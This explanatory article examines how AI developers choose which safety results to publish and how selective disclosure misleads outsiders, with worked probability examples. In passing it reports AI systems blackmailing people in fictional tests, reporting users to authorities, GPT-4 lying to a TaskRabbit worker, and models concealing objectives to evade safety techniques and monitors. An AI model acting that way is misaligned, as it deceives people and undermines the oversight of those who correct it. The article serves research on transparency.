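# Selective disclosure of favorable safety results by AI developers

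## How AI developers produce and publish safety research

AI developers, the companies that train and release leading AI models, also do much of the research on keeping those models safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all employ people to develop safety methods, which are techniques that should make a model behave safely or detect when it does not, and to test them on the company's own models. Each company decides which results to publish, and some are never released. If a company chooses based on how the results came out, for instance by publishing successes and withholding failures, that is selective disclosure, and outsiders will overestimate how well the methods work.

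### Two safety methods

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, the developer turns it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. One family of safety methods changes the text the model is trained on before post-training. Internet text contains many stories and articles about AI systems turning against people, and a model might learn from them that AIs behave this way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. The obvious remedy is to train the model on documents about AI systems that behave well.

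Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. The models behaved worse after training on documents about badly behaved AI and better after training on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a test of whether this holds for a commercial model. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems choose the right action, another trained on the same number in which they choose the wrong one, and the third skipped the documents. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out the usual safety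 training because it might have hidden the effect they were looking for.

The three versions of the model ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The pattern did not hold on tests less like the documents. In five of seven tests of chat behavior, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AI or bad AI. In one of the other two, the model that had read about bad AI behaved better. In tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

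The second example is a probe that flags harmful requests. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to score one property, such as whether the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products for each word or piece, and averages these sums over the whole prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the developer's system can block the request or send it for further review. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

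In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so the team designed new probes that handled them better. They also paired a probe with a full language model, which checks a prompt only when the probe's result is uncertain. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of prompts. Google has since deployed similar probes in Gemini.

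Probes can also raise false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Negative results, null results and the denominator

A negative result is a finding that a method failed, did worse than a simpler alternative, or did harm. A null result is a finding of no detectable effect. The two overlap. OpenAI's agent tests, for example, produced a null result that also counts against the method, because the documents were meant to improve behavior. The researchers described their findings as "early negative results".

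Papers that report a success often also contain negative and null results. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defense. They also tried eight other wordings of the instructions for their language-model classifier, saw no significant improvement and kept the original. They report that null result in one sentence and an appendix. It is too small for a paper of its own, but it would be useful to other teams considering rewording their instructions.

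The denominator is the full set of tests that a developer ran, published or not. A success means less when it is the best of a hundred attempts than when it is the only attempt. In May 2026, two months after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published a much more favorable result for a similar idea. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave) and fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario fell from 65% to 19%.

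They also write that "iterating through many variants of datasets" was one of the most important parts of the work, and they describe several variants that did poorly. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists a temptation very similar to the one in the test lowered the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the transcripts by a different score was even less effective. Readers therefore learn about part of what was tried. They learn less from a remark in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an article about a safeguard that uses a probe to screen all traffic. The team "iterated on many different approaches" before settling on this one, but the remark doesn't include how many it tried or how badly the others did.

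A single experiment has a denominator of its own, made up of all the measures the researchers took. One of OpenAI's seven chat tests was a blackmail scenario too, and it was the one chat test on which the model that had read about good AI clearly behaved better than the model that had read about bad AI. Had the researchers reported that test alone, their negative result would have looked like a promising method. (The two companies used different documents and different models, so their findings do not contradict each other.)

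### From the experiment to the public

A safety result starts with an experiment in which a researcher trains a model or a probe and tests it. That researcher is the first person who can keep the result from being published. Writing up an experiment takes time, and a failed one may be recorded only in a chart that a few colleagues see. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff of the developers, attributes most unpublished safety work to mundane causes such as lack of time or improvements too small to seem worth a paper. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff there are "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh how useful a publication would be against the effort of producing it.

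If the researcher writes up the result, colleagues and managers read it first. They may ask for more experiments, use the method in a product, or propose publication. A manager can also keep the result from going further without forbidding anything, by moving the people involved to more urgent work.

Publication then needs approval from people outside the research team. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) is the most detailed public description of such a system, though it is old. Google already reviewed papers for trade secrets and similar problems. In 2020 it added a second layer of review for topics it considered sensitive, including bias in its own services, and asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work. If a researcher drops a topic at that point, it never yields a result, so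 it is also missing from any count of the results a developer has produced. Reviewers could also ask for changes later. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about one paper, on language models that reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, before it was published.

Google's arrangements have since changed, and other developers have their own. According to the essay on closed-door research, legal, communications, strategy and leadership teams decide whether to publish, though its author admits to some speculation about the teams' motives. Approval has also become harder to get at some developers. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gave that as a reason for leaving Google DeepMind after seven years, and a former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author much the same about OpenAI.

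Besides following written procedure, staff have to judge what their employer will tolerate. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, the lead author of its negative-result post, in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings leave staff "guessing where the line is", but OpenAI disputes their account.

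### Where results come out

The most demanding channel is a paper at a scientific conference. Outside researchers review the paper, expect a new contribution with full evidence, and can reject it. Anthropic described its probe-based safeguard in an article on its website and in a technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Researchers can also post a paper online as a preprint, which their company can block but outside reviewers cannot.

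Informal research blogs have a lower bar for publication than papers. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper" and compares it to a lab notebook. The company wants to use the blog to share work that it would otherwise not have published, and the post on training documents appeared there. In a forum post, *Announcing: OpenAI’s Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI researcher recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected, research that "didn't really have a place to go" because it was too short or informal for the main company blog. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is also for early findings that its team does not think warrant full publication.

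Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post their informal work directly on public forums. One of them, replying to the announcement, argued that a separate website mainly serves to improve the company's reputation by attaching its name to the research. That seems right, and it implies that publishing a bad result under the company's name could hurt its reputation.

A developer may also report a result in a paragraph of a system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. A system card has to cover the whole model, usually in time for a release, so it has little room for the history of any one method. The developer decides what goes in, within any legal limits, without review by a conference committee.

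California's SB 53, a state law on large AI developers, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI set fairly loose limits on selective disclosure of safety results. Both start from categories of risk. *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A failed safety method is relevant to such an assessment only insofar as it bears on one of the risks. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what developers should disclose about those models.

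Safety research may also go unpublished, which is the default and needs nobody's approval. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is not published, but Leo Gao, a researcher there, maintained that most of its research on threats to human survival is. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing staff who worked mostly on more everyday dangers such as hate speech and self-harm.

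### Why outsiders depend on developers

Outside researchers often cannot repeat a developer's safety experiments, as they could in many other sciences. To test training documents under realistic conditions, OpenAI's researchers imitated the company's production training, and one of their chat tests used real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A university group has neither the production training process nor the conversations. It can study smaller models, as Tice and colleagues did, but it took a developer to discover that the effect they found at that scale largely faded in OpenAI's experiment.

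Limited computing power is another barrier, sometimes even for the developers. Google DeepMind's team found that training probes directly on long prompts increased the computing power needed more than tenfold for similar results, so it looked for designs that didn't require training on long prompts.

Developers increasingly use their most capable models for research and engineering inside the company, where outsiders cannot use them and, as Charnock and colleagues note, there is little outside oversight. Some of these models may never be released. Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) reports that employees of the two companies fear certain unreleased models are too unsafe to release. If a safety method fails on such a model, the developer may be the only one who ever knows.

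Outsiders can do some safety research without special access, such as training probes on models whose parameters are public. Developers also invite some outsiders to test non-public systems, but they decide whom to invite and what to show them. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers access to safeguards that were not public.

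For almost everything else, outsiders have to rely on what developers publish. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists 19 items dated January to July 2026, but readers can't tell how many experiments were behind them. The published results will be a biased sample if researchers, managers or lawyers are less likely to let a failure be published than a success. If a developer instead published a random tenth of its results, outsiders would know less than the developer, but what they knew would be representative.

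## What counts as selective disclosure

A developer discloses a result selectively if it would have made a different decision about publishing had the same study, with the same question, design and cost, come out the other way. For example, a company is disclosing selectively if it keeps quiet about a probe that missed half of all attacks but would have written a paper if the probe had caught nearly all of them. If the company would have kept quiet in either case, perhaps because it never publishes anything about its probes, it is being secretive but not selective.

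This counterfactual test resembles one used in medicine. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for judging whether missing evidence has distorted a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of many studies. Its users must decide whether a result is missing "because of the P value, magnitude or direction" of the finding, meaning its statistical significance, its size, or whether it favored the treatment. They can't observe the investigators' motives directly, so they look for signs. It is suspicious if investigators planned to measure something and never reported it, or if they gave full figures for the significant outcomes and wrote only "not significant" for the rest. A faulty instrument or a loss of funding would be an innocent explanation for a missing result.

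Some writers on AI use the term more loosely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind them. Casper and colleagues think a report wasn't in the company's public relations interest, and if that was the reason, the silence was selective. But if Microsoft wouldn't have explained those choices after a smooth launch either, the silence was ordinary secrecy, and it is hard to tell which it was from a single case.

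### Selection without fraud

A developer can disclose selectively without stating anything false. If OpenAI had reported only the blackmail test from its experiment with training documents, every number in the post would still have been correct. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) uses the analogy of a town vote. Officials hold back 10% of the ballots, all from an area strongly opposed to the proposal, and declare the wrong result even though every ballot they count is genuine.

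Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied how much someone can influence people using only genuine results. They started with the American tobacco industry, which in the 1950s funded research on smoking and published only the research that supported its position. They call this biased production. The industry also promoted favorable studies by independent scientists, a practice they call selective sharing.

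Weatherall and colleagues then built a computer model in which simulated scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Simulated policy makers run no experiments. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the scientists' results that favor the old treatment. Small experiments vary by chance, so there are usually some such results. Under many settings, the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policy makers became nearly certain that the old one was better. Biased production also misled the policy makers, though often less effectively. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that misleading the public does not require outright fraud, which is riskier.

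An important limit of the model is that its policy makers take each result at face value and don't account for the propagandist choosing which results to share. Real readers may be warier, especially of a company writing about its own product. The effect also doesn't depend on bad intentions. In another version of the model, journalists who try to report "fairly" on both sides mislead people in a similar way.

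### Practices that look similar

Safety hoarding means keeping a successful safety method private for commercial advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research*, the essay that introduced the term, also applies it to work that a company withholds to avoid bad publicity. It is better to keep these apart, because hiding a working method leads outsiders to underestimate what is possible, while hiding a failure leads them to think the method works.

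Hoarding can still meet the counterfactual test, because a failed method would have given the company no advantage to protect. The selective disclosure then works against the method rather than in its favor. If the company made the whole project confidential before anyone knew the outcome, the secrecy is not selective. The essay also describes an odder case, in which a developer hides a working method that costs too much to use, so that nobody can criticize the company for not using it.

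Developers also have good reason to withhold some dangerous details, such as a prompt that reliably gets a released model to help with a weapon. They can still report that an attack succeeded in 40% of attempts without publishing the prompt. A developer that also conceals the attack's success has withheld a result it could safely have published had the attack failed. This may be the right decision, but it meets the test for selective disclosure, and outsiders will think the safeguard is stronger than it is.

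Lack of time is the most common excuse for not publishing, and it is often true. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) reviewed 54 surveys of researchers with unpublished studies. In the median survey, lack of time or low priority accounted for 33% of the unpublished studies, and unimportant or negative results for 12%. If a shortage of time affects good and bad results equally, outsiders learn less, but what they learn isn't skewed. However, researchers who can't write up everything have to choose, and Song and colleagues point out that it makes sense for them to choose the "wonderful results", which have a better chance in a leading journal. The test is therefore whether the team would have found the time to publish a success, and the researchers may not know. *What happens to qualitative studies initially presented as conference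 abstracts* reports a survey that included 39 people with unpublished studies. Most of them denied that the findings were the reason, and lack of time was a common theme in their comments, though one wrote that the findings "were not so interesting".

Developers choose which topics to study before they have any results, so the test doesn't apply to that choice. The choice can still mislead outsiders, though. Casper and colleagues note that some problems are much easier to measure than others. For example, it is fairly easy to catch a language model making openly prejudiced statements, but harder to catch subtler bias in how it describes different groups. If developers mostly study the easy problems, outsiders may find the lack of bad news about the hard ones reassuring. They would then be too optimistic about the models, even though no method's test results were exaggerated.

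A flattering study design makes a method look safer than it is, even if the developer publishes every result. A developer might test a safeguard only against weak attacks, or test a training method only on questions that resemble the training documents. Standard tests can have the same flaw without anyone intending it. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability, so a method that only made a model more capable could appear to make it safer. Choosing the test after seeing the scores, however, is selective disclosure, since the developer withholds the worse scores because of how they came out.

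Finally, a developer may avoid an experiment because its staff expect a bad result. Again there is no result to withhold, and the ROB-ME tool treats an outcome that nobody measured as missing for a reason unrelated to the result. That rule is sensible for a drug trial with a written plan, but it is too lenient here. Outsiders are left with much the same gap in the evidence as if the developer had run the experiment and withheld the result, and in both cases they will tend to overrate the method. Avoiding an experiment can also be hard to distinguish from withholding a result. If a researcher runs a small pilot, sees the method failing and cancels the full experiment, the pilot is a result and the test for selective disclosure applies to it.

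### Hard cases

A paper may present one successful method and mention a failed one in a single line of the appendix. The failure is public, but the result still determined how much the researchers disclosed, because they would have given the whole paper to the failed method if it had worked. Page and colleagues treat a similar case in medicine as selective non-reporting. When a trial report describes pain scores only as "not different between groups", nobody has a figure to put into a meta-analysis. A careful reader loses little if the single line gives the scores and explains what the researchers tried. Google DeepMind's team briefly reported trying eight alternative wordings for its classifier's instructions, which is a mild example at most.

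Suppose a developer announces a promising method, soon finds that it doesn't work, and publishes the failure a year later, after dropping the method. Medical researchers use the term time-lag bias for the tendency of studies with positive results to come out sooner. The test here is whether the company would also have waited a year to announce a success. Other teams may have spent that year building on the method. The delay is more defensible if the researchers spent it making sure that a bug hadn't caused the failure, provided they check their successes for bugs just as carefully. A fixed waiting period for all results is not selective. The essay on closed-door research cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If that rule covers good and bad results alike, it delays the information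 outsiders get without biasing it.

The same newspaper report contains a case with mixed motives. Former researchers described Google DeepMind as reluctant to release papers that might help competitors, or that might make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. For a paper that would do both, the test is whether the company would have released a version that was just as useful to competitors but flattering to Gemini. If it would have, blocking the paper was selective, even if the concern about competitors was sincere. If it would have blocked that version too, the bad result made no difference. Nobody outside the company can run this comparison on one paper, and managers may not be sure themselves why they blocked it. With enough papers, an investigator could check whether flattering ones were released more often than unflattering ones that were equally useful to competitors.

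The hardest case may be a team that publishes only polished work. Its rule doesn't mention results, and the team may apply it honestly. But polishing takes months, and people would rather spend months on something that worked. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found this pattern among 221 survey experiments by academics. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the experiments with null results, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Among the studies they wrote up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. Somebody who examined only the decision to publish would have missed the bias, because most of the null results had never been written up.

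The test must therefore apply as soon as a result exists, rather than when someone submits a draft. By that standard, the team is disclosing selectively even though nobody on it decided to hide anything. Franco and colleagues also heard from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought such results were unpublishable, nine had turned to other projects, and two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples that were easier to recruit.

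### From selective disclosure to mistaken beliefs

The concern about AI developers comes down to a short argument:

1. Developers run more tests of safety methods than they publish.
2. Whether they publish a result depends on how it came out.
3. Outsiders do not fully correct for this.
4. So outsiders overrate the methods that developers report.

Several credible accounts from staff establish that developers run more tests than they publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an Anthropic employee who said in late 2023 that the company didn't publish all its safety research, though its policy was to publish even when doing so hurt it commercially. Counts of tests run and published would be more useful, because the possible distortion is much larger if a company publishes a tenth of its tests than if it publishes nine-tenths.

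The claim that publication depends on the result needs much better evidence. Ideally, an investigator would start with a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results, which medical researchers call an inception cohort, and then find out what each study showed and whether it was published. The list has to come first because, as Page and colleagues explain, completed studies with positive results are easier to find afterwards. Franco and colleagues used the archive of a program that ran experiments for academics, and they emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies they could not trace. About 60% of the studies with strong results had been published, compared with 20% of those with null results. All the proposals had passed peer review before the experiments began, so the null results are unlikely to have come simply from worse studies.

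Outsiders have no complete list of the tests AI developers have run, so they rely on weaker evidence, such as testimony from staff, leaked drafts, and retests in which a method does worse than its developer reported. Published failures are some evidence against selective disclosure, but weaker than they may seem. A company might test 100 methods, find that 20 work, and publish 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Publishing those failures would give it a reputation for candor, yet 65% of its published results would be successes, compared with 20% of all its results.

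To show that outsiders don't correct for selective disclosure, researchers would have to measure what outsiders believe. They could ask regulators, customers or other safety researchers how well they expect a published method to work, and compare the answers with later independent tests. They could also show two groups the same paper and tell only one group how many other attempts the company had made. If the uninformed group is more confident in the method, its members hadn't allowed for the unreported attempts. The simulation by Weatherall and colleagues can't provide this evidence, because they assumed that its policy makers don't correct. Some outsiders may overcorrect and dismiss good methods because a company reported them.

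Even if all three premises are true as worded, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The selection also has to favor success. If developers withhold their best methods more often than their failures, publication still depends on the result, but outsiders will underestimate what developers can do. The missing tests must also be relevant to the methods that developers report. An unpublished failure of one method is weak evidence about a different method that the company tested thoroughly and described in full. The failure matters a great deal if it was an earlier attempt at the same method, or if the company tried dozens of methods and reported the one with the best score, since part of that score was probably luck.

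## Reasons to withhold unfavorable results, and reasons to publish them

Whether developers are keener to publish successes than failures depends partly on what they expect to happen after they report that something went wrong.

### What a bad result can cost

The most obvious reason to withhold unfavorable results is to avoid bad press. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in tests its Claude models would sometimes blackmail people, or contact the authorities about a user's apparent crimes. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* said many news articles had vilified Claude as a result, and thought the press was punishing the only company that openly published such research. Another reader replied that Anthropic had seemed to present the reporting of users as a feature, though its system card called the more extreme cases "concerning". Favorable results carry less risk of bad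 press, since few journalists write about a model that behaved well.

A developer can also lose customers over a bad result. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes safety as a persuasive selling point for Anthropic's business customers. Clients of the software company Salesforce, especially those in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. If Anthropic found that one of its safeguards didn't work, publishing the finding would weaken that selling point, while publishing a success would strengthen it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

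Customers care more about some kinds of failure than others, though. Another commenter on the essay argued that a business has little reason to ask how much its supplier adds to the risk of human extinction, because everyone shares that risk. It does have a reason to ask whether the model will leak the business's secrets.

Legal liability is another reason to withhold unfavorable results. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed it first among the ways safety problems could hurt investors. A written record of a failure can show that a company knew about a defect and when it found out. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of General Motors, which knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. The company recalled about 2.5 million vehicles some ten years later. It paid $625 million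 for 399 claims, including 124 for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

The example also gives a reason to disclose, because hiding a defect can end up hurting a company more than admitting it. Internal memos are evidence too, so a company that worries about lawsuits may discourage staff from running a test or writing it up. Companies have much less reason to worry about an experimental method that never went into a product, since nobody was relying on it.

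Securities law sometimes pushes companies toward disclosure. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A general warning like this offers some legal protection without telling other researchers which techniques failed or how badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound as normal as possible.

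Finally, publishing unfavorable results may prompt new rules or direct government action. Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, as saying that the US government's reactive regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. He was talking mainly about companies hesitating to release products, but a developer that expects officials to delay its next model also has a reason not to disclose a failed safeguard.

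### Effort, secrecy and costly methods

A failure often takes longer to write up than a success and earns less credit. One good result is enough to show that a method can work, but a bad result may be due to a bug or poorly chosen settings, so a careful team has to try several versions before it can advise others against the method. The effort therefore discourages researchers from publishing failures more than successes, even when the failures wouldn't embarrass them. The academics whose survey experiments Franco and colleagues traced had no product to protect, but they still didn't write up most of their null results.

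Other reasons for secrecy apply more evenly to favorable and unfavorable results. A safety technique may also make models more capable, and a company may want to keep it from competitors or think it too dangerous to spread. Some researchers also worry that training on papers about misbehaving AI will make models more likely to misbehave, a problem Alex Turner named "self-fulfilling misalignment." Turner suggests filtering the training data and doubts that self-censorship would make much difference. Although the worry in principle covers any paper on the topic, in practice it would hold back mostly alarming results, because a paper about a model that behaved well adds a reassuring document to the training data.

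*On closed-door AI safety research* also defends withholding an alarming preliminary finding for a short time while researchers check it, since repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

Developers that feared criticism for not using a costly method would instead withhold evidence that it works. If this motive were common, most published methods would be cheap ones that developers already use. The probes described earlier fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence that the motive is common, because companies would put more work into cheap methods anyway.

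### Why a developer might publish bad news

Alarming findings attract attention, and researchers sometimes produce them for that reason. In Anthropic's best-known blackmail exercise, a model read fictional company emails, learned that an employee was having an affair, and could threaten to reveal it. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the remark in March.

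The remark suggests that a dull result would have defeated the purpose of the exercise, though it is one person's account of that purpose. If every model had declined to blackmail anyone, the team would have had little to describe to policymakers and might not have published the exercise as prominently, or at all. The remark doesn't show that the result was wrong or that Anthropic hid any others.

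Alarming findings can also support a case for regulation. After Anthropic endorsed California's law on large AI developers, according to Kahn, White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it played up threats to win rules it was best placed to follow. Sacks called this cynical, but a company that sincerely wants regulation has just as much reason to publish frightening results. A company that opposes regulation has less. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so branded it as the safety-conscious company.

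Publishing unfavorable results may also attract customers. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a summary of a WIRED article, likens public reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to crash tests, which improve the product and reassure buyers. But independent organizations run standardized crash tests and publish the scores whether or not the manufacturer likes them, while a developer reporting on its own model chooses the tests.

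Researchers usually want to publish, whatever their employer wants. Publications make them known outside the company, and some will leave if approval to publish becomes too hard to get, as Carlini did. This pressure leads companies to release more research of all kinds, though it probably has a stronger effect on successes, which help a researcher's career more.

Publishing a failure can also save other developers and university groups from spending months finding out the same thing. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues with people who work on self-driving cars. One complained that the companies' cars kept driving around the Bay Area collecting the same data, and another guessed that every company hoped to have the only dataset with the secret information in it. Saving others this work gives a developer little commercial reason to publish, because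 the developer has to write up the failure while other teams get the benefit. It may even gain if a rival wastes six months. The staff who publish for this reason are mostly those who care whether AI goes well regardless of who builds it.

### White hat bias

People with good intentions can also distort research. In *White hat bias* (2010), Cope and Allison used that name for distorting information to serve ends that people see as righteous, and took their examples from obesity research. Two studies found no effect of sugary drinks on obesity, but 84% of the citations of one and 66% of the citations of the other misleadingly suggested an effect. Allison had an interest of his own, because he had funding from the food and beverage industry. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* adds the example of a paper that blamed vaping for heart attacks, many of which had happened years before the patients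 started vaping. The journal later retracted the paper.

Bias toward alarming results is easy to miss. According to *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research*, bias in favor of industry is well established, while similar bias among researchers without industry ties is ignored. AI developers are an unusual case because they are the industry, and an alarming result about their own model looks like an admission against their own interests. Readers may therefore scrutinize it less than they would a favorable result.

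In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They argue, without using the term white hat bias, that most safety researchers are worried about powerful AI and may over-interpret signs of it going rogue. The researchers who ran the blackmail exercise had blocked other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as they acknowledged in their supplementary material.

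An older example is a story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herbert Terrace, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this, funders abandoned the field, and the prospect of losing funding that way is a strong incentive not to publish a negative result. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to report how often a behavior occurs and to run control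 conditions, such as giving a model the same conflict between instructions in a harmless story about recommending desserts. They don't conclude that AI systems can't scheme.

White hat bias could also lead people to hide failures. Staff who believe the world is safer with their company in the lead may see protecting its reputation as a good cause.

### Misbehaving models and failed safeguards

A developer has much better reasons to publish a test in which its model misbehaved than a finding that its safeguard does not work, though both are unfavorable results. Anthropic's blackmail exercise, for example, was fictional, so nobody was harmed. It made the model look powerful, gave policymakers a story they could cite, and raised a problem that Anthropic could later report progress on, as Kutasov and colleagues did when their training reduced blackmail in a similar test. A report that a safeguard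 does not work contradicts what the company has told its customers, and it may help attackers.

Journalists seem to prefer stories about misbehaving models too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Most other coverage led with the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which had risen from "very low" to "low".

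The failure of an experimental method, such as OpenAI's training documents, is barely embarrassing because the company hadn't promised the method to anyone, but it isn't exciting either. The main obstacle to publishing the result is the effort it takes.

A developer can sometimes choose which kind of bad news to report. If a model gets past a monitor, the company can use the same data to write a paper about the model's skill at evasion or about the monitor's weakness. Anthropic warned investors that its models are better at getting around some safety techniques, which also means that those techniques work less well than they did.

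Each of these incentives would produce a different published record. If developers mostly fear bad press, lost sales and lawsuits, they will seldom report that a safeguard in use has failed, and when they do, it will be late and with a fix attached. A former OpenAI policy researcher has said that publishing a problem is much harder without a solution. If the main obstacle is the effort of writing up results, failed experiments will go unpublished even when they would embarrass nobody, and more of them will appear once a company opens an outlet with a lower bar, as OpenAI did with its alignment blog. If developers want attention or regulation, they will publish many vivid cases of misbehavior and few tests in which the model behaved well. A developer that cared most about its credibility would report failed safeguards about as readily as working ones, even before it had a fix, and would leave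 out only the details that attackers could use.

Several of these patterns could hold at the same company. Outsiders might then overestimate both how much models misbehave and how well safeguards work. The two errors might partly cancel out in an overall estimate of risk, but someone deciding which safeguard to rely on would still be too optimistic.

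## How selection distorts beliefs about which methods work

An outsider who reads about a successful test needs to know how many other tests the developer ran to judge how likely the method is to work. A made-up example shows how much this number matters.

### One reported success

Suppose a developer tries 100 safety methods, of which 20 work. The developer's test comes out positive for 80% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't, so 16 working methods and 8 of the other 80 test positive. An outsider who hears about one of these 24 positive results should therefore raise the probability that the method works from 20% to 16/24, or 67%.

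Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests on every method and announces a success if any of them is positive, without mentioning the rest. A working method has a 20% chance of failing each test and a 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, chance of failing all five, so practically all 20 working methods are announced as successes. A useless method has a 90% chance of failing each test and a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of failing all five. The other 41% of the useless methods, about 33 of the 80, pass at least once by luck. The developer therefore announces about 53 successes, of which 20, or 38%, are real.

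The announcement reads the same in both cases, so an outsider who assumes there was only one test will estimate 67% when the correct figure is 38%. The correct figure is 56% if the developer ran two tests and 48% if it ran three. With 20 tests it is 22%, so the announcement gives the outsider almost no information.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a general formula for this. Let R be the number of methods that work divided by the number that don't (here 20/80, or 0.25), α the chance of a false positive, β the chance of missing a method that works, and n the number of tests. Then:

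probability that the method works = R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

Ioannidis considered many separate teams studying the same question, but the same arithmetic applies to one developer that tests a method many times. He mentioned artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results.

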